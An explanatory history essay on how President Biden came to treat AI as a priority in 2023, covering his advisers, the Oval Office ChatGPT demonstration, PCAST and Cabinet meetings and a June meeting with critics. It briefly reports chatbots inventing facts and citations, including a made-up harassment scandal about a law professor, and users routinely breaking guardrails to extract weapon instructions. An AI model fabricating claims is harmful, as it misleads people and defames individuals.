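# How President Biden came to treat AI as a priority in 2023

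## Who advised Biden on AI, and what he had done before ChatGPT

Joe Biden was president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025. In the spring of 2023 he began to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a personal priority. He watched a chatbot demonstration in the Oval Office, questioned scientists, company heads and critics of the industry, and pressed his staff to move quickly. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this order in January 2025.

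Biden's administration had an AI policy before that spring. It dealt mostly with discrimination and civil rights, and the administration had developed it with a different sort of software in mind.

### What ChatGPT changed

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes replies to typed questions or instructions, called prompts. It builds each reply piece by piece rather than retrieving a stored answer. Each time, it picks a likely continuation, using patterns from the very large body of writing on which OpenAI trained it. It can produce a business letter, working computer code or a song in the style of a particular musician, but it can just as easily produce a false statement that sounds confident. Software that makes new text, images, sound or video in this way is called generative AI.

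Much of the AI that had worried officials until then did one job, such as scoring job applicants or matching a photograph to a face in a police database. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, described a paradigm shift from systems that learn a single task to general-purpose models that handle many. He made the point in an interview at CSIS, a Washington research institute, transcribed as *International AI Policy* (2024). The new models are also hard to inspect. Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, called them "black box in nature" in a Fortune interview, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023). She compared the state of the field to medicine before clinical trials, when someone could sell a powder without anyone knowing whether it cured or killed.

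Specialists already knew most of this, but the release of ChatGPT let everyone else find out by trying it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who had worked on AI policy at the White House until the summer of 2022, told CNN that ChatGPT had "democratize[d] the fear" and that Congress and the White House then worked on AI much more intensively. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, June 2023) reported that the surge of interest moved AI at the White House "from the margins to a central priority". Several people who had advised the administration told CNN they had worried before then that it was giving AI too little attention.

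Officials differ slightly on when AI became a priority. Buchanan insisted in Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024) that it had been one since 2021. Vice President Kamala Harris, who speaks first in the transcript of Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), likewise said that she and Biden had been working on AI before generative AI drew the world's attention. But in Hendrix's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2024), Prabhakar said that Biden and Harris "really turned their focus to AI" in the spring of 2023. These accounts are compatible if staff did the earlier work and AI later took up the president's own time, which is roughly what the documents suggest.

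### The advisers

Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate science policy across agencies. It has no regulatory role. Prabhakar, an engineer and applied physicist, took over OSTP in October 2022. She had run the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the 1990s and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, from 2012 to 2017, and had spent 15 years as an executive and venture capitalist in Silicon Valley. She told Margonelli (2023), in *How does this country do big things?*, that OSTP's job on AI was "technical ground truth", meaning helping people understand what the technology can and cannot do. She also co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts (Ambrose, 2023,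 *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*). By August 2023 she had talked with Biden about AI "several times", and she said he moved quickly from what it was to its consequences.

Jeff Zients had more power to act. *Who is Jeff Zients, Biden's next chief of staff?* (Serino, 2023) describes him as a businessman who had coordinated the administration's response to COVID-19, and Ballotpedia's *Jeff Zients* gives 8 February 2023 as his first day as White House chief of staff. From that spring, his office steered meetings of senior officials on AI two or three times a week. One of those officials called him an "accelerator" in Diamond's account, and Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023) also attributed the faster pace to his arrival. But he arrived just as ChatGPT was taking off, so it is hard to say how much of the hurry was due to him and how much any chief of staff would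 have ordered that year.

His deputy, Bruce Reed, sat in on the Oval Office demonstration and on Harris's meeting with AI company chiefs in May. After the executive order, he convened the White House AI Council, a body of top officials from across the departments (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions*, 2024). Reed was also the aide who told the Associated Press what Biden had seen and how he had reacted. Boak and O'Brien used that interview in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (2023) on the day of the signing.

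Buchanan came to the White House from Georgetown University in 2021 and worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council. In June 2023 he became special adviser for AI in the chief of staff's office, to coordinate the administration's work on AI. His own interests leaned towards security, and in Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) he spoke of applications he wanted the United States to have before China. He took the AI post after the April demonstration and the May meeting, so he is a less direct witness to those months than Zients, Reed or Prabhakar.

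Other officials were involved too. The White House (2023) readout of the May meeting lists the national security adviser, the commerce secretary, the White House counsel and the heads of domestic and economic policy among the attendees.

### A policy about rights

The administration's main work on AI before ChatGPT was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published on 4 October 2022 after a year of public consultation. Alondra Nelson, then a deputy director of OSTP, led the work, and most of it was done before Prabhakar arrived. The document sets out five protections. People should be protected from unsafe or ineffective automated systems, discrimination by algorithms and abusive uses of their data. They should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them, and they should be able, where appropriate, to opt out and reach a person.

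Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that it was for older Americans who lost health benefits because an algorithm changed, a student whom video surveillance software wrongly accused of cheating, fathers whom police wrongly arrested based on facial recognition, and Black patients who missed a kidney transplant because software rated their risk too low. In each case, an institution used a system to judge or sort a person. None of the cases involves chatbots or the danger that capable AI might escape human control. The agency measures that accompanied the launch had a similar focus. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (White House, 2022) lists stricter enforcement of the rules on reporting surveillance of workers, and guidance on hiring algorithms and disability law.

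The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was also "non-binding", according to a disclaimer at the front, which adds that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". But its section on safe and effective systems called for testing before deployment, continued monitoring afterwards, independent evaluation, and a willingness to keep a system off the market or withdraw it. Biden's refrain in 2023, that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, closely resembles those recommendations.

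On 16 February 2023 Biden signed *Executive Order 14091* (2023), which came some months after ChatGPT but belongs with his earlier AI policy. The order is about racial equity across the federal government, and only a handful of its clauses mention AI. It requires agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity", but only to "consider opportunities" to consult their civil rights offices about such systems and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. Data & Society's *A New Executive Order Ties Equity in AI* (2023) said that Biden had made the fight against algorithmic discrimination central to his equity agenda. That seems generous given how few clauses cover AI, though the order does link AI to civil rights law. Biden later described the order as telling his Cabinet to root out bias in AI, which makes it sound more focused on AI than it was.

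Some actions before 2023 do not fit the pattern. Buchanan pointed out that the AI-related controls on chip sales to China also came before ChatGPT, and those were about national security. NIST released a framework for managing AI risks in early 2023. But when Biden spoke about his record on AI that year, he cited the Blueprint first.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most of Biden's conversations about AI took place in private. Outsiders can learn about them only from transcripts of his public remarks, accounts by people outside government who attended, and what his aides later told reporters.

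Transcripts are the firmest of these sources because they record the day, the place and the words. Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023) places him with PCAST on 4 April, and Biden's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023) places him there again on 27 September. But transcripts tend to end before the private discussion, which is the interesting part. In April Biden spoke briefly and promised to "hush up", and reporters asked a question before the session closed. In Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 20 June, he said that he had a lot to learn and then asked the press to leave. A transcript also doesn't prove that what a president says is accurate. On 1 June Biden told graduating Air Force cadets about an Oval Office meeting with leading AI scientists,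 and the Washington Examiner quoted him saying there were 12 of them before correcting it to eight. The passage shows that he said this and wanted the cadets to know that some of the scientists were worried, but it doesn't name the scientists or date the meeting.

Official readouts, such as the one for the 4 May meeting, are weaker evidence than transcripts because they are the White House's own summaries. For that meeting, Biden also posted a video, from which Fox News took his remark to the company chiefs about "enormous potential and enormous danger".

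Outside participants can describe the closed part of the June meeting. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was among those who afterwards called Biden "very engaged" and said that he asked good questions. Their accounts are more credible because they did not work for him, but they were his guests, saw him for one meeting, and could not know what he did with what they told him. The White House also included Reich's comment in *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), its own digest of press coverage.

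Aides saw far more, and for several episodes they are the only source. They also had every reason to describe an alert and curious president, above all in interviews timed for a signing ceremony. Small errors creep in as well. Within months of the event Prabhakar told Margonelli that Biden had announced the AI companies' voluntary commitments, a set of safety promises without legal force, in late June. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has him speaking alongside the companies' representatives on 21 July. And the accounts do not always match: Axios reported that Biden had "experimented" with ChatGPT himself, while in Diamond's version an aide did the typing. (Both could be true, if Biden called out the requests or tried it on another day.)

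Aides' accounts are more convincing where they agree over time. Zients told CNN in June that progress on AI had to be measured in weeks, and Prabhakar said in August that the urgency came "directly from the top". So when Zients quoted Biden in October as demanding speed, aides had already been describing that urgency for months. But both aides belonged to the same small circle, so their agreement is weaker support than an outsider's notes would be.

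### Biden's AI engagements in 2023

The last column gives the kind of evidence behind each entry.

| Date | What Biden did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Signed Executive Order 14091, with its clauses on bias in AI | Text of the order, signed by Biden |
| Early April | Watched ChatGPT at work in the Oval Office | Insiders' account, in Diamond |
| 4 April | Met PCAST about AI at the White House | Transcript of opening remarks by Biden |
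| 4 May | Dropped in on Harris's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google | Readout from the White House |
| 1 June | Told Air Force cadets of a meeting with eight AI scientists | Public speech, quoted by the Washington Examiner |
| Early June | Called the technological change that AI presents "staggering" at a news conference | Public remarks, quoted by Diamond |
| 20 June | Met researchers and advocates in San Francisco | Transcript of opening remarks by Biden; participants |
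| 21 July | Spoke on AI as seven companies made voluntary commitments | Official record from the Office of the Federal Register |
| 27 September | Met PCAST again, in San Francisco | Transcript of opening remarks by Biden |
| 2 October | Took an update on AI at a Cabinet meeting | Transcript, in Biden's *Remarks Prior to a Cabinet Meeting* (2023) |
| 26 October | Went through the draft executive order with aides for 70 minutes | Press account of a closed meeting, in Boak and O'Brien |
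| 30 October | Signed Executive Order 14110 | Transcript of remarks by Biden |

At least one date is missing. Boak and O'Brien counted two Cabinet meetings that discussed AI. On 2 October, Biden told his Cabinet that they had talked about it "last meeting". The Cabinet had met on 6 June, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks in a Cabinet Meeting and an Exchange With Reporters* (2023), and that may well be the meeting he meant.

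## The chatbot and image demonstrations in the Oval Office

Prabhakar showed Biden ChatGPT in the Oval Office in the spring of 2023, and almost every detail of what they asked it comes from her. She told the story more than a year later, first to Wired and then in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), a short profile published in September. Business Insider's *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time. Here's how that went* (Varanasi, 2024) and a Quartz article both retold the Wired interview. The three versions mostly agree, but their agreement adds little support because she is the source for all of them.

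### What they asked for

The first prompt was about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, which Biden had represented in the Senate for more than three decades. New Jersey came up because Biden had just given the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who is from there. In TIME, Prabhakar called the case "relatively obscure", though Biden knew about it.

They asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, a child of six or seven. According to Quartz, the reply opened with "OK, kiddo" and went on to compare the lawsuit to having a fight with someone. Next they asked for a legal brief, the written argument that lawyers submit to a court, in this instance the Supreme Court. Prabhakar remembered the result as very formal. Then came a song, which Varanasi describes as being in Springsteen's style. None of the three accounts prints a line of the brief or the song, so it is impossible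 to judge whether either was any good. (Bruce Reed later said that Biden had seen AI produce fake images and bad poetry, which may be a review of the song.)

Biden also saw a picture of his dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's Resolute desk in the Oval Office. Varanasi implies that the chatbot made it. Quartz describes a demonstration of an image generator, which is more likely because ChatGPT only wrote text at the time. TIME doesn't mention the picture.

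According to Prabhakar, Biden reacted by saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." He already knew about the technology, but in her view the session gave him direct experience of it.

### The lawsuit

None of these accounts names the case. According to FindLaw, New Jersey and Delaware have litigated their boundary along the Delaware River in the Supreme Court three times, each time in an "original action", a suit that starts in that court. The third case, decided in March 2008, is by far the most likely, because Biden was then a senator for Delaware and the previous ruling, in 1934, came before he was born.

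The first suit ended with a compact that the two states approved in 1905 and Congress ratified in 1907. In the second, the court settled the boundary in a way that was bound to cause trouble. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules for Delaware in state water boundary dispute* (2008), Delaware controls the river up to the low-tide mark on the New Jersey shore. A long pier that starts in New Jersey therefore enters Delaware almost as soon as it reaches the water.

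British Petroleum planned such a pier for a terminal on the New Jersey side that would unload liquefied natural gas. The pier would have reached about 2,000 feet into Delaware's territory, and Delaware's environmental department refused permission. New Jersey sued in 2005, arguing that the 1905 compact let it control structures attached to its own shore, even where they crossed the border.

The ruling depended largely on the compact's phrase "riparian jurisdiction", meaning authority over matters connected with the riverbank. The court held that this authority was not exclusive, according to the environmental law publication ELR's summary, *New Jersey v. Delaware* (2008). Both states have some authority over a project that starts in one and extends into the other. The vote was 6–2. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion, quoted in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules for Delaware in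 River Construction Dispute*, held that Delaware could not stop ordinary projects but could refuse this one because it went "well beyond the ordinary or usual".

### Why the case made a good demonstration

A search engine could have found the 2008 opinion or a news story about it, but probably not a version for six-year-olds, since hardly anyone had a reason to write one. To write it, someone has to drop the compact, the low-tide mark and the word "riparian", and keep the quarrel between two neighbors who both want a say over something that starts in one yard and sticks out into the other. A brief needs the legal terms and precedents, and its author has to take a side, while a song can leave out most of the law but needs a voice.

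ChatGPT has no separate program for each of these jobs. The words "first grader" make short sentences and playground comparisons more likely, while "legal brief" makes headings and formal argument more likely. The model can use whatever it learned about the river dispute in training for all of them. Biden could see in a few minutes, without a technical lecture, the shift from single-task systems to general-purpose models that Buchanan described. Because he knew the case, he could also tell whether the answers were broadly right.

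People write briefs and songs for a living. Prabhakar later told Hendrix that generative AI could change, and perhaps seriously affect, many professions whose creative work had once seemed beyond computers. Biden, who trained as a lawyer, would probably have understood this easily.

### What Biden could not have seen

An obscure case is a good test of whether a chatbot can adapt its material, but it also makes invented facts more likely. A model trained on little about a subject can still answer fluently by filling the gaps with plausible guesses. Guesses are especially risky in a legal brief, because citations to earlier cases follow a rigid pattern and a chatbot can easily write one for a decision that no court made. Biden might have noticed if ChatGPT had named the wrong winner, but he could hardly have spotted a false citation from memory 15 years after the ruling. None of the accounts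 mentions anyone checking the brief.

The requests were also benign. In an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press, published by Fortune, Prabhakar said that people "routinely" break a chatbot's guardrails, the limits its maker places on its answers, and coax it into explaining how to build a weapon. She also worried about subtler harms, such as a system absorbing bias from its human training data, or someone combining scraps of personal data, each harmless alone, into a revealing picture of a person. A single session is a poor way to find either problem. To detect bias, for example, a tester would normally compare many answers about different groups of people.

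Some uses of AI don't lend themselves to demonstrations. In Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024), the transcript of a public conversation, Prabhakar said that AI was already behind online advertising, airline ticket prices and mortgage decisions, but "a little hidden". Chatbots and image generators put it "in your face". The harms that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had addressed were mostly of the hidden kind. A family losing a mortgage because of a faulty score is a serious harm, but it is harder to demonstrate than an image of a dog at the president's desk.

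Prabhakar also told Hendrix that whether a model is safe and effective enough depends on what someone uses it for, and that medical advice is a completely different matter from ideas for new forms of poetry. By that standard, the song and the picture were close to the safest uses. Nobody was going to file the legal brief, but it was the only demonstration that resembled work in which a mistake could hurt someone.

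The session was least informative about what stronger systems would do. At Brookings, Prabhakar recalled that when she ran DARPA, about a decade earlier, machine learning was already valuable for finding patterns in cyber intrusions or sorting through an Ebola survivor's antibodies, but she and her colleagues thought it was "not that good" with speech, translation and text. Had she given President Obama a demonstration then, it would have been a poor guide to what AI could do in 2023. Biden's demonstration was limited in the same way, since it showed him what a chatbot could write that spring in answer to questions from people in the room. He would have had to learn by other means how a more capable system might behave, especially one that could take actions without someone approving each step.

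### The date, and what the White House confirmed

The session probably took place in early April 2023, the date Diamond's inside sources gave in a CNN account that June. TIME places it six months before the executive order, which would be the end of April if exact, but the figure seems rounded. The timing of the medal also fits a spring date, though "just given" could mean a few days or a few weeks earlier.

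By 4 May 2023, officials were telling reporters that Biden had tried ChatGPT. *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*, a Reuters report by Bose and Shepardson, quotes an unnamed official as saying that he had "experimented with it" after extensive briefing. The Associated Press also cited White House officials as saying he had tried it, and Axios reported that he was "fascinated".

The public confirmation was vaguer. Rev's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre 5/04/23 Transcript* (2023) records a reporter asking that afternoon what Biden had asked ChatGPT. Jean-Pierre acknowledged the questions about whether he had used it, said "Yes", and then confirmed only that aides had "extensively briefed" him and that he knew how it worked. She gave no example of a prompt and said she hadn't asked him for his thoughts on it.

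Reuters' unnamed official had used the same phrase, "extensively briefed on ChatGPT", so both may have been working from one prepared answer, with the experimenting left out at the podium. The press reports could also go back to a single official, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations. They still show that Prabhakar didn't make up the basic event a year later, because they date from within weeks of the session. They don't confirm the details about the first grader, the brief or the song.

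Nor does TIME help with the question of who did the typing, since it has only "they" prompting the chatbot.

### How Biden questioned his science adviser

After the song, Biden "immediately went to" the question of how people would use the technology, Prabhakar told TIME. He wanted to know what other countries were doing and what the implications and risks were, and "then we were off to the races," she said.

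She had described the same habit earlier, in the August 2023 interview in Fortune. She called Biden "laser-focused" on understanding AI and its uses, and said their talks were "very exploratory, but also very focused on action". She was referring to several conversations and didn't mention the demonstration. The interview came more than two months before Biden signed the order, so she can't have invented the pattern after the signing.

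That makes it fairly believable that Biden moved quickly from the technology itself to its effects. It is weaker evidence that he understood those effects well, because Prabhakar worked for him and the questions she reports are ones an experienced politician might ask about almost any new technology. Her replies would reveal more, but neither interview includes them.

Prabhakar told Margonelli that her office's first task on AI had been "shining a light on the fact that this was something that required major focus" from the White House. The session would fit that effort, though she may not have chosen the subjects, since Quartz reports that Biden himself asked about the lawsuit. If so, the demonstration was a kind of advocacy as well as staff work, and Prabhakar was describing the success of her own effort.

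### Did the session lead to the executive order?

Press accounts tend to link the demonstration to the executive order. Varanasi writes that Biden later asked his team to address the risks of AI, which led to the order (which the article wrongly calls "legislation"). TIME suggests that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar, citing the demonstration as the reason.

The timing lends this some support. Biden saw the chatbot in the spring, his aides worked faster on AI for the rest of the year, and he signed the order in October. Direct experience can also persuade people when a memo doesn't. Many people had read about ChatGPT without much interest before they tried it.

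But the work had started to speed up before April. Axios dated the change to Zients's arrival in February. Shivaram (2024) notes in *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, a report for NPR, that Biden first saw ChatGPT around the time the rest of the country was discovering generative AI. Alondra Nelson told Shivaram that the administration was under pressure after ChatGPT came out, and that it moved fast. Biden would have faced the same headlines and questions from reporters even if he had never seen the song.

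Prabhakar gave a broader explanation in *Her job* (Harvey, 2024), an E&E News profile published a week after Varanasi's article. The profile traces the order to discussions that covered safety and security, discrimination, privacy, civil liberties and jobs. "All of those had to be dealt with," Prabhakar said. A chatbot demonstration could have raised few of those subjects. The order's requirement that companies share safety test results with the government, for instance, needed people who knew what such tests involved and what the law allowed.

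The demonstration may well have made Biden more curious and more impatient, and an impatient president can make his staff work faster. But there would probably have been an executive order without it. Prabhakar told Margonelli that her office initiated the 4 May meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. By then she had a chief of staff who wanted quick results, and millions of people were already using the technology.

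## Two meetings with his science advisory council

On 4 April 2023, probably within days of the ChatGPT demonstration, Biden met his outside science advisers to talk about AI. He met them again on 27 September, about a month before he signed the executive order. He had seen AI write and draw in the demonstration. The scientists could tell him about AI that forecasts weather or works out the shape of a protein, which few people outside research had seen in use.

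### How the council works

PCAST descends from a committee that President Eisenhower set up in 1957, weeks after the launch of Sputnik. In January 2021, Biden's order *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2021) replaced Donald Trump's council with a new one that would last two years unless he extended it. That September he amended the order to allow up to 32 members, according to the campaign group CAIDP, and named 30. The announcement, archived by the American Presidency Project, called PCAST the "sole body of external advisors" on science and technology policy. Twenty of the 30 belonged to the National Academies, and two were Nobel laureates.

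By the spring of 2023 the council had 28 members, including its three co-chairs: Prabhakar, Caltech chemical engineer Frances Arnold and MIT geophysicist Maria Zuber. Members keep their outside jobs. Eric Horvitz, for example, was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, so some of Biden's advice on AI came from an executive at a company that sold AI.

Small working groups draft reports to the president, and the full council debates and votes on them in public. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), the minutes for 30 March, records one such session. In the livestreamed meeting, members unanimously approved a report on extreme weather and discussed another on public health workers. Nobody from the public spoke during the comment period. In closed "preparatory" sessions, members discussed topics for new working groups and prepared for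 their AI meeting with Biden.

PCAST's *2023 meetings* links to agendas and minutes for the public sessions, but for the two meetings with Biden it has only his remarks and, for September, a video. It isn't public who proposed AI as the subject of the April meeting. Prabhakar is the obvious candidate, given her efforts to get the White House to focus on AI.

### The April meeting

Biden first met this council on 20 January 2022, according to the White House's *President Biden Meets with PCAST* (2022). He met it again on 4 April 2023 in the State Dining Room. He thanked the three co-chairs and told the group that, as vice president, he used to keep President Obama's science council late because he wanted to learn more.

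Biden said the meeting was about the opportunities and risks of AI. He said AI could help address disease and climate change, but could also pose risks to society, the economy and national security. He also wanted to discuss privacy, bias and disinformation. According to Miller's (2023) Associated Press report, *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe for individuals*, the White House had said beforehand that he would use the meeting to press Congress for laws to protect children and curb data collection.

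He did so, but announced no new policy of his own. He asked Congress to limit the personal data that technology companies collect, ban advertising aimed at children, and make companies put health and safety first in their products. The first two requests were mainly about social media, and only the third had much to do with chatbots. Russell Wald of Stanford, quoted in Arise TV's *Biden says tech companies must ensure AI products are safe*, said Biden was "setting the stage for a national dialogue".

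Almost nothing is known about the private discussion. The minutes record only that members prepared for it in one closed session and went over it in another in May. The best clue is a speech Prabhakar gave on 30 March, which Ambrose quotes. She complained that "deep-pocketed companies" were driving the most advanced AI research, and said the administration wanted to give other researchers shared computing power and data. She may well have told Biden the same thing five days later, but there is no account of it.

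### The council's own work on generative AI

In May, PCAST set up a working group on generative AI. The physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao led it, and Horvitz was one of the seven other members. In its call for public comments, PCAST (2023) listed risks that included disinformation, impersonation, bias, loss of privacy and damage to intellectual property, but its five questions to the public concerned only false or manipulative content. They included how people could verify where a recording came from and how to stop machine-written messages from drowning out what citizens tell their representatives.

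There was some evidence for that second worry. On 19 May the council held two public panels on AI, which Prabhakar missed because she was at the G7 summit in Japan. According to the minutes of PCAST's May 2023 *Public Meeting*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell said her team had used an earlier version of ChatGPT to write letters about guns, health and schools, then sent them to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few replied. Several people told Kreps that AI might soon be corresponding with AI. In her other experiments, most people couldn't tell machine-written text from human writing. They trusted it because it contained quotations and specific details, even when those were wrong.

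Sendhil Mullainathan of the University of Chicago described how ChatGPT had made up a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor, a worse invention than a false citation. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu worried about wages. He had found in his research that office software and robots took over tasks without creating enough new ones for the workers who lost them, and he feared AI would do the same.

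The other panel was more cheerful. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure in seconds. Determining a structure in the laboratory can take years. AlphaFold had predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins, and biologists were using them to look for drugs and improve a malaria vaccine.

Biden didn't attend these panels, and it is unclear how much he heard about them. But Greene, Tao and Horvitz all met with him in September. The working group also consulted Ben Buchanan, whom PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) lists under his old post at the National Security Council.

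### The September meeting

The second meeting was at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. The White House gave the guest list to the reporter covering the event for the rest of the press. Collins (2023), in *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023*, named 14 council members, half the total, and counted 14 people at the table with Biden. Prabhakar and Zuber attended, as did five of the working group's nine original members: Greene, Tao, Horvitz, the economist Jon Levin and the physicist Saul Perlmutter.

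The agenda covered AI and healthcare. According to the White House transcript, Biden said that AI could "transform research" and that he looked forward to learning more. He also mentioned its risks in general terms and said foreign leaders kept asking him about American leadership on AI. He said he had met 10 or 12 of the major figures in AI and found "vast differences" among them over its potential and dangers.

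Biden promised executive action on AI that fall and said his administration would keep working with both parties on legislation. By then 15 companies had made the voluntary commitments, up from seven in July. He also announced money for patient safety, including research on antibiotics against drug-resistant bacteria.

Reporters left at 12:22, and Biden's motorcade set off for a fundraiser at 2:49, so the private part lasted less than two and a half hours. Inez Fung, an atmospheric scientist at Berkeley who took part, said in KTVU's *Biden pledges action on patient health, AI initiatives during Bay Area visit* that she "came out totally floating on air". She thought Biden understood that AI was the major scientific transformation of the moment. She also said he was concerned about wildfires and wanted fire crews to have compatible radios and better equipment. Fung wasn't on Biden's staff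 and spoke within hours of the meeting, but she gave no example of anything he asked about AI.

### The universe and the 100-year flood

Boak and O'Brien reported that a Nobel Prize-winning physicist told Biden how AI could explain the origins of the universe, and that another scientist showed him how it could model 100-year floods. They did not name either scientist or give dates.

The physicist was almost certainly Perlmutter, who, according to the White House's *Saul Perlmutter, PhD*, won the prize for discovering that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He was also on the council in April, so his name doesn't show which meeting it was, but September is more likely. GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* describes that meeting as about AI's role in research, while Biden's April introduction was mostly about safeguards. Only Prabhakar, Zuber and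 Biden were due to speak in front of the press in September, so any talk by Perlmutter would have been in private.

If the flood model was also presented in September, Fung most likely presented it. KTVU lists extreme weather among that day's subjects. Steve Pacala, who had led the council's weather report with Levin, wasn't on the September list, so if he presented the model, the talk was probably in April.

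A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one is about 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰). If climate change doubled the yearly chance to 2 percent, the 30-year chance would be about 45 percent. Planners have usually estimated the yearly chance from past floods, which works only while the climate stays roughly the same.

The alternative is to simulate the coming decades many times and count how often the extreme event occurs. Pacala told the council in March that this would take hundreds of runs on a fine geographic grid. Conventional models repeatedly solve the equations of the atmosphere, which takes a lot of computing time. An AI model can learn from earlier weather data how conditions usually develop, then produce an approximate forecast much faster. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, told the May panel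 that her system made medium-term forecasts about 45,000 times faster than current models. Tao later gave a more cautious figure of up to a thousandfold for parts of weather and climate work. Either speedup would let scientists run enough simulations to capture rare events.

But a model trained only on past weather can be wrong in a new climate for the same reason that old flood records can. Anandkumar said her team had to build in scientific knowledge, including the constraints of a spherical Earth, to get stable results over longer periods.

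The claim about the universe sounds grander than what Tao told the council in April 2024. According to PCAST's *Public Meeting* (2024), he said AI had sped up simulations of cosmological hypotheses and might one day help produce new fundamental theories. Cosmologists simulate universes under different assumptions and compare them with the real sky, so faster simulations let them test more assumptions.

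Biden couldn't have judged these uses of AI by trying a chatbot, as he could with a song in the style of Springsteen. He needed a scientist to tell him whether a flood estimate was any good. The council's members were also willing to doubt impressive results. When Tao presented AI's prediction of millions of new materials as a success in 2024, Greene said that nobody in her field, which studies materials such as superconductors, believed DeepMind's discoveries would help them find new ones.

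### The two Cabinet discussions

The better documented of the two Cabinet discussions was on 2 October, when Biden put AI on the agenda alongside gun violence. According to Good Morning America's *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, he urged his Cabinet that month to draft AI recommendations together. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead on national security.

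The earlier discussion was probably on 6 June. Biden's public remarks that day were about the debt limit and investment and did not mention AI, but reporters were in the room for only six minutes. *Pool Reports of June 6, 2023* (Willis, 2023) lists Prabhakar among the participants, but this is weak support because she held Cabinet rank and might have attended anyway.

PCAST could only advise, while the Cabinet secretaries ran the departments that would have to carry out an order.

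### Was loss of control on the agenda?

In his public remarks at the two meetings, Biden didn't mention loss-of-control risk, the danger that capable AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. In April he spoke of privacy, bias and disinformation, and in September he didn't specify the risks.

The council's own work supports this. None of the working group's five questions addressed loss of control. Someone who posted *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, noticed that and wondered whether existential risk might come up anyway. At the May panels, Acemoglu contrasted machines that outdo most people with machines that complement human abilities, but his concern was jobs and skills. The minutes omit members' questions to the speakers, so someone may have raised loss of control then.

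Someone may also have raised it with Biden in private. He had evidently heard AI's developers disagree about its dangers, though he didn't say which ones. In June he told Air Force cadets about a conversation with eight scientists, but he placed it in the Oval Office and the April meeting was in the State Dining Room, so we can't use his account as evidence of what was said in April.

The executive order assigned PCAST a report on how AI could help research into major social and global problems, and left national security, education and jobs to other bodies. PCAST sent Biden the report on 29 April 2024.

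## The June 2023 meeting with researchers and advocates in San Francisco

Between his two sessions with PCAST, Biden spent part of the afternoon of 20 June 2023 with eight people from outside government at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco, where the second PCAST session would take place in September. The group included people who had built AI systems and career critics of the companies that sell them. Prabhakar and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, also attended. Seven of the eight guests talked about the meeting afterwards, so outsiders know far more about it than about Biden's private discussions with PCAST.

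### The eight guests

*Biden meets with tech company critics on AI*, a Washington Post report by De Vynck and Lima, described the guests as civil society leaders who had criticized Big Tech. This description fits three of them best. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, had become famous for attacking social media companies. Jim Steyer, a longtime children's advocate, ran Common Sense Media. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against the harm AI does to people it misjudges.

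As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini built a mirror that would overlay another face, such as Serena Williams's, on her reflection. The software kept losing track of her dark-skinned face but easily detected a white mask, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She set out to build robots. She ended up exposing big tech* (2023). She then tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, she recalled that Microsoft's program made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men, while commercial products misclassified some groups of darker-skinned women about 47 percent of the time.

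Companies could overlook an error that large because, she said, women of color made up less than 4.4 percent of the faces in the government's test sets. If 44 of the 1,000 faces in a test belong to darker-skinned women, a program can fail on half of those women, get everyone else right, and still score about 98 percent.

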